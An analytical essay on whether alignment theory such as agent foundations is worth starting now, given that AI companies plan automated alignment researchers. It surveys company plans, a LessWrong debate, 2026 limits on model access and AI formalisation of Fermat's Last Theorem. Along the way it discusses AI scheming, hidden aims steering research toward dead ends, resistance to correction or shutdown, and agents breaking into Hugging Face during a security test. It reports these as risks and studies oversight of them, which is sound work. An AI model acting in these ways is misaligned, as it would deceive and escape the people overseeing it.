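# Foundational alignment research as groundwork for AI research assistants

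## Slow alignment theory and the arrival of AI researchers

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Some of the theoretical work looks likely to take decades. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are also trying to build AI that does research, and they expect to have it within a few years, so alignment researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to start on a thirty-year problem now. The answer depends largely on how far an AI system could get with a half-finished theory, and on whether anyone could tell if it had completed the theory correctly.

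### Alignment and its theory

Developers mostly align today's language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then answer questions, write code and so on) with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the models' answers and developers train the models towards the highly rated ones. This works about as well as the raters do. If a model writes a plan that no rater can follow, a high rating shows only that the plan looked good. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new research team, argues that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so methods that rely on human supervision will not carry over to such systems. Nobody has tested this yet. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before he moved to its rival Anthropic, describes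 present work as alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman yet.

Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour, change the training and look again. A theoretical agenda begins somewhere else, with a notion that alignment seems to depend on and that nobody can yet define exactly. The people who work on it look for a formalism, meaning a set of exact definitions in which they can state a question and attempt a proof. Then they try to prove things that would hold for any system that fits the definitions, however capable it is. The best-known family of such agendas is agent foundations, theoretical research that seeks exact definitions and theorems about agency, goals, reasoning and decision-making. Its questions are easy to state loosely:

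- What is an agent? A thermostat, a chess program and a person all push the world towards some outcomes rather than others, and theorists have no agreed definition that settles which of them has goals.
- How should a reasoner handle logical uncertainty, that is, uncertainty about facts that already follow from what it knows, such as a digit of pi that it has not had time to compute?
- When does an agent accept correction, given that a system with almost any goal will do worse at it once people switch it off, and so has a reason to resist?

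Alignment theory is slow for several reasons. The hard part is usually finding the right definition before proving anything, since a wrong one can yield valid theorems that have no bearing on real AI systems. No proof can establish that a definition describes real systems well enough for its theorems to matter, so this remains a modelling assumption. Experiments help little when the systems in question do not exist yet, and few people do the work. Formalisms have taken a long time to arrive in other fields too. Pascal and Fermat calculated odds in games of chance in 1654, but the axioms of probability that mathematicians now use date from Kolmogorov's book of 1933.

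### Timelines

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The level matters as much as the date, since AI that can do a researcher's job and AI far beyond any human might arrive months or years apart. In 2023 OpenAI thought that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, could arrive before the end of the decade. By November 2026 some estimates were much shorter. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human help, was less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

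On numbers like these, the slow agendas look hopeless if people go on doing all the work. A programme that needs thirty years of human work would be only a tenth finished if AI overtook its researchers in three. Some researchers with short timelines have therefore turned to experiments on current models or to public advocacy. But for several years the leading AI companies have been planning for AI to do some of the research.

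### The plan to automate alignment research

In March 2022, Leike proposed on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem* that people could build a minimal viable product for alignment instead of solving the problem outright. The term comes from software, where it means the simplest useful version of a product. In alignment, it would be an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning the next system.

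Leike had several reasons for thinking this the easier target. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster than they do and try many things at once. It would not need the open internet, nor would it have to tell people everything it knew, so long as it was helpful some of the time. He also thought it easier to recognise a promising alignment idea than to come up with one. If so, a person could ask for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. Much of his argument depends on that premise. One drawback he saw was that day-to-day alignment research looks a lot like ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that speeds up alignment would probably speed up AI in general.

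The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later argued for aiming at AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. If people can work out unaided how to align a superintelligence, they can also build this lesser system, which is no harder, and use it for the rest of the work. If they cannot, the lesser system may still be within their reach, and it may be their only way to solve the problem. He grants that it might not be enough either, and that people would then have to hold off building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers. Carlsmith distinguishes building such a system from what he calls hand-off, the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. People could keep checking an AI researcher's work for a long time, even if it were better at research than they are.

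In July 2023, OpenAI made the idea into a programme with a new Superalignment team under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) describes three things OpenAI's alignment team had already been working on: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate, and training AI to do alignment research. The new team made the third its main goal. It planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", meaning an AI system that does alignment research with little human help. It would then run this system on vast amounts of computing power and align superintelligence step by step from there. Leike described the system's job that month in a podcast episode, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), as everything from choosing research directions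 to running scripts.

To check whether it could trust the first such researcher, the team planned to use AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge unaided, an approach known as scalable oversight. It also planned to search automatically for bad behaviour and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them. The team gave itself four years, until July 2027, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

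Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power the company had promised.

OpenAI kept the goal in a broader form. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it says that it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that such a system could also be an alignment researcher. It adds that nobody can assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published broadly similar plans.

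*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines how these plans would work. Developers start with an AI agent that they are confident is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of that agent work with people on how to align a slightly more capable agent, and the researchers combine the evidence into an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming either. If that probability is high enough, the new agent helps align its own successor. People delegate more of the research at every round. The hope is that each step will be small enough for the agents that have to take it.

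### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues think that this plan could go badly wrong even if no agent ever schemes, because of the kinds of task that alignment research involves. A crisp task has clear success criteria on which experts agree. Proving a stated theorem is crisp because a competent checker can determine whether the proof is valid. A fuzzy task has no such criteria. For example, two able readers may disagree about what a research paper implies without either having made a mistake.

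Fuzziness alone does little harm. Anyone can tell whether a photograph has a bus in it, though hardly anyone could write down the rule. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it.

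Physics recovered because physicists could keep running experiments. People who work on making AI more capable can do the same, since they can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers mostly want to know whether a powerful system would take harmful actions after its release, and they cannot safely release it to find out. They instead measure proxies, such as honesty test results or the behaviour of weaker models, and someone has to judge how well these proxies predict what the powerful system would do. That judgment is imprecise, and mistakes in it may not be discovered in time.

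Theoretical work includes both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Once someone has defined an agent and stated a precise conjecture about it, finding a proof is crisp, but judging whether the definition captures anything important about real AI systems is very fuzzy. Carlsmith, who makes a similar distinction, is most hopeful about automating alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal methods. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which people can check mainly by thinking hard about it.

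### How much research AI systems do in late 2026

OpenAI says that by September 2026 it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that people can direct to do well-specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, counted as eight-hour days of running time, for every workday of human labour. Running time is a poor guide to results, and the company expects research as a whole to speed up less than such figures suggest. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, high-level planning made up a minimal share, and people still set the priorities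 and judge which ideas to pursue.

Anthropic published a different measure, its R&D Automation Index, the same month. The index grades work on another Epoch AI scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas Anthropic measured. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack and other internal records, so the grades depend on how well those records describe who did what.

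Both companies are measuring AI research in general, of which alignment is a small part. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and about 12% where AI was doing the research. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

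The one outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely as a research assistant to people who stayed in control. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding is better supported for those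 tasks than for other work. Outsiders cannot check much of the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

AI systems in late 2026 can prove research-level theorems, and at Anthropic AI systems have found training methods that reduce particular alignment failures. People still dispute how well these systems choose definitions and research directions. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in one of Anthropic's tests the best model's proposal for the next step in a research session beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Picking the next step is a much narrower task than deciding what an agent is, and the same summary lists choosing which problems matter and noticing dead ends among the things people still do better. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in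 a response to METR that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), reads METR's report as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its 2028 system to set its own research questions.

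## The argument for starting work that AI systems will finish

For now, people choose what AI researchers work on, and they can only choose among lines of research that someone has already thought of. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2025) uses this point to defend work that people have no hope of finishing themselves, mainly agent foundations and similar theory. He accepts that AI takeoff, the period in which AI improves very quickly, may be only years or months away. He still thinks people should develop the theory as far as they can before then, because they could prompt a later AI system with even a hopelessly incomplete agenda and have it continue the work.

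### The premises

Nesov does not number his premises, and he takes the last one more or less for granted. Laid out in order, they are:

1. AI systems that can carry on alignment research will exist before the deadline, meaning before someone builds AI so capable that a failure to align it would be catastrophic.
2. People can direct those systems better along a line of research that people already partly understand.
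3. Where nobody has started such a line, people must rely more on the AI's own judgement of what to study.
4. AI systems will then actually pursue the line that people chose, with enough effort to matter.

If all of these are true, partial progress today makes the theory more likely to be ready in time, even if human researchers alone would have needed another thirty years to complete it.

The window between useful AI researchers and dangerous AI might be very short. Haiku, a commenter under Nesov's post, thinks the plan is hopeless for similar reasons: the AI that people want as an assistant is misaligned, it accepts correction less readily as it grows more powerful, and safety research could not outpace capabilities research even from an equal start. Events in 2026 support some of this. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test.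 According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm while it trains and tests models, so it keeps them in sandboxes and thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. But a model in a sandbox can still prove theorems, and Leike's original proposal for an AI researcher did not need the open internet. People may be able to get a good deal of theory from systems they do not trust, provided they can check it.

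How much human direction adds depends on the AI. A half-finished agenda does not help a system that cannot do theory, and a system does not need one if it picks research problems better than any person and people have good reason to trust it. Nesov's argument is strongest between these extremes, when AI carries out research well but chooses problems badly, or when it might choose well but nobody can be sure of its motives. The situation in late 2026 looks a lot like this, since OpenAI's agents carry out well-specified research but do very little of the planning.

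The doubt about motives would remain even if AI systems developed excellent research taste. Suppose developers ask a system to solve alignment on its own, and it returns with extensive theory on a question nobody had considered. People then have to judge the question as well as the answer. A system with hidden aims could pick a respectable topic that leads nowhere. If people picked the question themselves, they can at least notice when the system drifts from it. Another commenter, Kajus, observes that the whole idea depends on whether people can trust the future AI. That's right, but people have to trust it with less if they choose the direction.

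Nesov also thinks any research "rebalances the mix" of directions that are clear enough to hand over to AI systems. Because most of the field is experimental, an AI system told to extend it would probably produce more experiments. Developing a neglected theory far enough for others to describe it adds another direction to the mix. That can matter even when the theory is in poor shape, because a busy research manager is more likely to assign a question that somebody has already written down.

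### Why it does not depend on long timelines

In a comment under the post, David Manheim gives a simpler defence of slow research, which is that AI may take longer than people expect. He thinks superintelligence could be a long way off even if something close to human-level AI arrives soon, and that aligning the earlier system would not necessarily solve the problem for the later one. People who treat their most likely scenario as certain will therefore undervalue research that would be useful in the others. Manheim strongly agrees with Nesov, but this is a different argument, and it is much weaker for someone who is confident that timelines are short.

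Rough algebra shows how the two arguments differ. Let V be the value of having the finished theory in time, and let p be the probability that timelines are long enough for people to finish it themselves. On the simpler argument, starting now is worth at most about pV, which falls to zero as p does. Nesov's argument adds a further (1 − p)qdV, where q is the probability that AI systems take up the theory before the deadline when timelines are short, and d is the amount by which early human work raises their chance of finishing it. For someone certain that timelines are short, p is zero and early work is still worth qdV, which is 3% of V if q is 0.3 and d is 0.1.

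Those numbers are invented, and the algebra cannot show that 3% is enough to justify a career. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thinks short timelines still make long-horizon research less useful by roughly a factor of ten. If Nesov's premises hold, his argument establishes that the research keeps some value. Even for someone who accepts the shortest timelines, whether the research is worth doing can still depend on q and d.

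The two arguments also favour different habits. A theorist who expects decades can start with the easy parts, leave the hardest definitions to the next generation and pass on much of what they know in conversation. None of this suits a theorist who expects an AI system to take over the work in two years and who must write down anything they want it to use. Kabir Kumar suggested that a more accurate title for Nesov's post would say that the value of long-horizon research lies in prompting future AIs. Another commenter, Mis-Understandings, thinks that the most important things to leave are a way to verify the approach and information about whether it will ultimately work, and that this favours approaches in which people can do the hard part first.

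The argument is less secure for theoretical work than for research on ageing. The commenter avturchin points out that much ageing research consists of collecting data on very slow processes. If nobody follows a group of people for twenty years, no later AI can recover the missing data. But an AI system might reach in a week a definition that took people ten years, so it is less obvious what early theoretical work provides that AI could not produce itself.

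### What early work could provide

Nesov mentions several benefits of early work without separating them. It could give AI systems a direction, a stock of definitions and results, or a record of human judgement, and it could also produce people able to oversee those systems. These benefits deserve separate treatment because they require different amounts of resources, and some would keep more of their value than others once very capable AI arrives.

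A research direction takes the least work to provide. For example, someone who has thought about logical uncertainty can ask an AI system how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and can explain why an answer would matter for alignment. This takes a few pages and a person who has noticed the question. For this purpose the agenda can be as incomplete as Nesov allows. It does have to address a real problem, because an AI system that follows instructions well will also do a lot of work on bad ones.

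A stock of definitions and results takes much longer to build. For logical uncertainty, it might include a proposed standard, such as that a bettor with limited computing power should not be able to win unlimited money by betting against the reasoner's probabilities. It would also include theorems about which procedures meet the standard, and examples of procedures that meet it but still do badly on questions that matter. Given these, an AI system can start on the cases where the standard breaks down. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the alignment group Timaeus founded in 2026 to pursue theory with automated research, thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If so, a good definition would greatly help whoever works on the problem next. Definitions are also the contribution most open to the objection that a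 capable AI would soon come up with them anyway.

The record of human judgement is easier to overlook, because published papers leave out most of the decisions theorists constantly make about whether a definition misses the point or a conjecture is worth proving. Nesov calls current human research "the data for aligning" early automated research. He thinks the judgement of people now working on alignment makes it possible to write prompts that are more knowably useful. Resolution describes this knowledge as tacit, because researchers acquire it through long experience and intensive mentorship, and says nobody knows how to transfer it to models deliberately. Its plan is to bring experts together, give them many chances to exercise their research taste, and gather data from which models can learn.

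A failed agenda can still be valuable as this kind of record, because the reasons for giving it up are judgements too. But a record preserves mistakes as well as insights. An AI system that learned its research taste from physicists of the 1870s would have learned to take the aether for granted. Alignment theorists don't yet have an equivalent of the Michelson–Morley experiment to correct them, so the record is most useful when it includes their disagreements as well as the view that prevailed.

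Finally, working on a theory produces people who understand it. One participant in an online discussion about whether to fund PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, made an early version of this argument. The participant thought agent foundations would be most useful in two situations. In the first, progress towards human-level AI stalls and people have time to design highly reliable agents themselves. In the second, developers build a minimal viable product for alignment, a moratorium stops anyone from building superintelligence, and AI systems work on aligning it, perhaps starting from existing agent foundations research. The participant said this research would then help human overseers ground and evaluate what the AI systems produced.

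The other participant found this the most persuasive argument for agent foundations but was hesitant to bet on it. If a moratorium came, the participant argued, people would have much more time than they expected and could begin their slow projects then. Until that happened, they should work as if the decisive period were soon. This is a fair reply about theorems, which AI systems could produce quickly once the moratorium began, but it is much weaker about people, because a moratorium might last two years and a newcomer needs about that long to become any good at judging a difficult theory.

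He or she also asked two questions that nobody has answered. The first is whether the remaining work mostly needs conceptual breakthroughs, each resting on the last, or a lot of labour with existing concepts. The second is how quickly people's ability to oversee declines as the AI's concepts move beyond the ones people developed. A hundred people who know today's theory could follow the AI's research a long way if that ability declines slowly, but they might be lost after the first month if it declines quickly. John Wentworth, a theorist of agent foundations, has doubted in other writing that people can outsource alignment research they do not understand, so for him the most important thing early work supplies may be people who can follow the research.

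### Who would assign AI researchers to a neglected theory

AI systems will not continue even good groundwork unless someone puts them to work on it. Nikola Jurkovic raised this problem in the top-rated comment under Nesov's post. He imagines a workforce of AI agents inside an AI company, where the human leaders, or agents they defer to, choose what to pursue. If the leaders don't respect a long-term bet, the agents will probably never pursue it and the earlier work will have been for nothing. He concludes that current researchers should put a lot of effort into building credibility and a widely agreed account of how their work would help. He allows that agents might see the value of an unpopular direction and persuade the leaders to give it computing power, or might have enough autonomy to pursue it without asking.

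Wentworth replied that Jurkovic had asked a good question but had entirely the wrong picture of who decides. No company has a significant lead it can protect, he said, and the most advanced models do not stay private for long. If even one leading company keeps selling access, researchers elsewhere can use nearly the best models to work on any theory they like. In April 2025, nobody needed a laboratory director's approval to do this. He therefore thought theorists should spend their effort learning to use AI researchers productively.

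Lucas Teixeira thought this overlooked computing power. Once AI can automate research and development, he expected AI companies to shift much of their computing power to their own research, until outside efforts could not compete. Wentworth answered that "labs" are not a single actor. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Facebook all had plenty of computing power, and only one of them needed to be willing to sell it. Teixeira replied that he had in mind something like *AI 2027*, a scenario published that month in which AI systems speed up AI research dramatically. In such a world, outside theorists have to finish before someone builds catastrophic AI, and the companies' own agents will be bringing that date forward, so finishing sooner than they used to is not enough by itself.

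Wentworth answered that building models and using them are different skills, so it makes economic sense for developers to sell to users, and that more capable AI does little to change this. He also doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all. This second answer seems plausible for pure theory. A theorist with ten AI agents may already receive more attempted proofs in a day than anyone could read in a week, and another thousand agents would mostly add to the unread proofs. The answer is less plausible for research that trains models to test a theory's predictions.

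Thane Ruthenis thought public access might end anyway, for reasons that would affect every company. Models might become so useful for cyberwarfare that a company selling them would face overwhelming lawsuits and political pressure. Or they might become so good at running businesses that a company would earn more by setting up its own start-ups than by selling access. (Another commenter doubted this, arguing that technology executives would mismanage businesses they did not understand.) Less drastically, companies might sell their best models only to large, wealthy customers whose identities they had checked. Ruthenis also thought that Wentworth's short gap between leaders and followers was misleading, because if progress accelerates, models released 90 days apart could differ as much as GPT-2 and GPT-4. Ruthenis suggested that a company friendly to alignment research should get close to a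 developer such as Anthropic early on, then share its access with a range of trusted researchers.

### Access to the best models in 2026

The cyberwarfare trigger came within about a year. In June, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI had restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. Anthropic had already taken its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The administration then let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. An executive order that month also set up what it called a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

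These restrictions came from one government and affected two leading companies in the same month. This is a problem for Wentworth's argument that it takes only one seller, which works best if sellers decide independently. It is also a problem for Jurkovic, because a theorist who had won over the leadership of either company would have run into the same restriction.

It did not last, though. By mid-November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Alibaba were all selling newer models to the public, and the companies were mainly holding back particular abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to release its Astra model broadly while initially limiting its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI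 gave GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic supplies it mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. Theoretical work, such as defining an agent, does not need these abilities, so the public models are probably about as good for it.

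The price is also manageable. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. TecAdmin lists Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top public models of Anthropic and OpenAI, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million for text that it has recently processed and stored. A Fable 5.2 agent that writes a million tokens a day and reads twenty million, nine-tenths of them from storage, would cost about $60 a day. Ten such agents running every day for a year would cost about $220,000, which a large research grant could cover. In 2025 Ruthenis worried about rumours of OpenAI models at $20,000 a month. That sum would now pay for about eleven of these agents.

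So an outsider with modest funding can use some of the best models for sale to do what Wentworth described. It is harder to say how far those models lag behind the ones that companies keep to themselves.

The lag seems to matter for mathematics. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with help from an unreleased version of Claude. A theorist would want these abilities, but outsiders could not use either model.

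Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic uses heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data but does not plan to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to sell. The model was noticeably better on many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. This suggests that the gap between Anthropic's internal and released models in August was real but not enormous.

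The lag could still grow. When Anthropic unveiled its Mythos Preview model in the spring, it estimated that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, Axios reported. Wentworth's claim that the best models do not stay private for long fits the lower end of that range but would be a stretch at the upper end. Ruthenis's point about acceleration also applies. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, as METR estimated, a six-month lag in October 2026 was equivalent to about eleven months at the earlier pace, or a little over eight using METR's lower figure of 1.4.

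Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest models can ever be released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a 24 November report based on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's account of the report, people inside the companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Both companies said that they might slow releases. OpenAI has already held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some internal training.

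Outside theorists would fall further behind every month if a company stopped selling new models but kept building them, whereas a halt to building would give them more time with the models they have. Employees at both companies have proposed both, so it is hard to say whether a slowdown would help or hurt theorists. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the companies are also considering a third option, access through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications. Theorists might do quite well with that, as long as the applications let them pursue their own questions.

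Teixeira's worry about computing power looks stronger for work inside the companies than outside them. By Anthropic's own figures, safety gets only a small share of its research computing power, and Resolution believes that safety research at AI companies has collapsed into too few bets, most of them purely empirical. If both are right, then a theory that depends on Anthropic's or OpenAI's own agents will, as Jurkovic predicts, get little of their time unless somebody senior supports it.

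A hint that this is possible came in June, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote warmly about Resolution, then called Sequent, in *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026). He wrote that the world needs better alignment techniques before AI systems begin to improve themselves, and that organisations like this one improve the chances of getting them. But he valued the group's independence and did not indicate that Anthropic would put its own agents to work on the theory.

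Resolution is the closest organisation yet to what Ruthenis suggested. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, whose alignment team ran a £30 million grant programme called the Alignment Project. They chose to stay outside the AI companies, partly so that they could speak up if alignment proved harder than people hoped. Their areas of interest include agent foundations. They hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if the early work goes well, because they expect most of the impact to come from automation, "which means lots of tokens". At the prices above, $100 million would run about 4,600 of the agents in the earlier example for a year, if the organisation spent nothing on people. Wentworth would presumably ask who would read the output. Part of Resolution's answer is that theory helps to sort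 good results from bad ones, since a proof, or even a rough sketch of one, can rule out many experiments.

Resolution also expects access to be a problem. It says some of the strongest models will not be widely available for significant periods after companies develop them. Companies may refuse to share these models with an independent group that has not invested heavily in security, and a government may prevent them from sharing at all. Unlike a theorist working alone, a large organisation can spread the cost of security across many projects. Resolution hopes to share its automation tools with smaller groups and may pass on funding to them, but it has not worked out how to share the tools while meeting the security requirements that companies are likely to set.

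## The claim that automation makes early work redundant

Even a theorist with all the access they want could find that automated researchers have no use for their earlier work. If an AI works fifty times faster than people, it does a year of human research in about a week. A team that spends ten years on a theory then saves it about ten weeks, and it may need some of that time to check the team's work. People who reason this way expect nearly all the alignment research that matters to happen at the end, and they see little point in starting early.

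In the 2025 forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, the author mentions occasionally hearing people say that "most of the relevant AI-safety work will be done at crunch time". The author suspects these people are short of ideas but concedes that their reasoning has some logic. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith strengthens the argument by adding that humans are slow and scarce, so AI as good as the top experts would get the same work done much faster.

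### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The best evidence that automation makes early work redundant comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language and proof checker that confirms whether a proof establishes a formally written statement. Translating an existing proof into Lean, which mathematicians call formalising it, is slow because every step must be written out. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads an effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) describes the project eight months into its five years of public funding.

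In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. On the fifth morning, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major component would take one to three weeks, but they proved the last part that evening, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

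Two earlier projects by the company Math, Inc. show how quickly the human share of the work has shrunk. In September 2025 its AI system Gauss formalised a strong version of the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, with what Math, Inc. calls targeted human scaffolding and review. A few months later, a team was formalising a proof about the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions and thought it needed six more months. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026), Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional case in two weeks, from the original paper alone. For Fermat, the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally told Claude what to prioritise.

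Now that Claude has formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, there is much less reason to spend the next three years doing it by hand. But Claude relied on earlier work. It followed a published exposition of the proof that Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s, took its opening step from the Imperial project's plan, and adapted 106 files from that project and a related one. It also built on Mathlib, which people had spent years writing. Nobody has rerun the job without these, so it is hard to say how much time they saved. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the code himself, and that in his view we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

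### The waiting rule

The astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when it makes sense to delay a long computation because faster computers are coming. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* is a joke paper, but its algebra is correct. It considers someone with a fixed budget and one long calculation to run. By Moore's law, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, so the person can either buy a computer and start today or wait and buy a faster one.

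Let N be the number of months the calculation would take on today's computer, s the number of months the person waits, and d the doubling time. A computer bought after s months is 2^(s/d) times as fast, so the calculation finishes after

T(s) = s + N × 2^(−s/d) months.

Each extra month of waiting costs a month and shortens the calculation. At the start, the first month of waiting saves about N × (ln 2)/d months, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Waiting pays if that saving is more than one month, which means if

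N > d/ln 2.

If computing speed doubles every 18 months (d = 18), waiting for faster computers saves time only on calculations that would take more than about 26 months on today's machines. For a longer calculation that would take N months if started now, the best wait is (d/ln 2) × ln(N ln 2/d) months, after which the calculation always takes d/ln 2, or about 26 months. For example, a 41.2-month calculation finishes about three months sooner if it starts after a year's wait.

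The effect is much larger for a job on the scale of an alignment theory. A calculation that would take thirty years on today's computer finishes soonest if it is started on a newer one after five years and eight months, and the whole job, including the wait, then takes under eight years. If research worked this way, slow theoretical agendas would be the ones to put off.

The astronomer buys a single computer, so starting early means being stuck with a slow one, but researchers can work on a theory today and hand what they have to an AI system next year. Starting early therefore does not by itself make them finish later. Early human work can still be wasted if the AI would have done the same work in days.

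### Why an AI's time horizon is not a speed

One could put AI's own doubling time into the formula. The best-known figure is for the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent has a given chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, or doubled roughly every three and a half months. With d = 3.5, the formula would imply that people should postpone any job longer than five months. They should wait about 21 months before starting on a theory that would take thirty years, and then expect AI to finish it in five months.

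This calculation is wrong because a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the figure is not the time the AI spends. An agent whose horizon grows from four hours to eight can do some tasks it used to fail, but it may not do the four-hour tasks any faster. Adding up small tasks doesn't turn a horizon into a quantity of work either, since METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

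An agent's horizon does not determine how long it needs to develop a theory in the way that a computer's speed determines how long a calculation takes. If the horizon is too short, the agent may never finish the theory, but if it is long enough, the agent might finish in a week. METR also notes that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs human help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and people will need longer to sort out each failure. To estimate a research speed-up from horizons, someone would have to measure how long people spend prompting the agent, waiting for it and checking its work.

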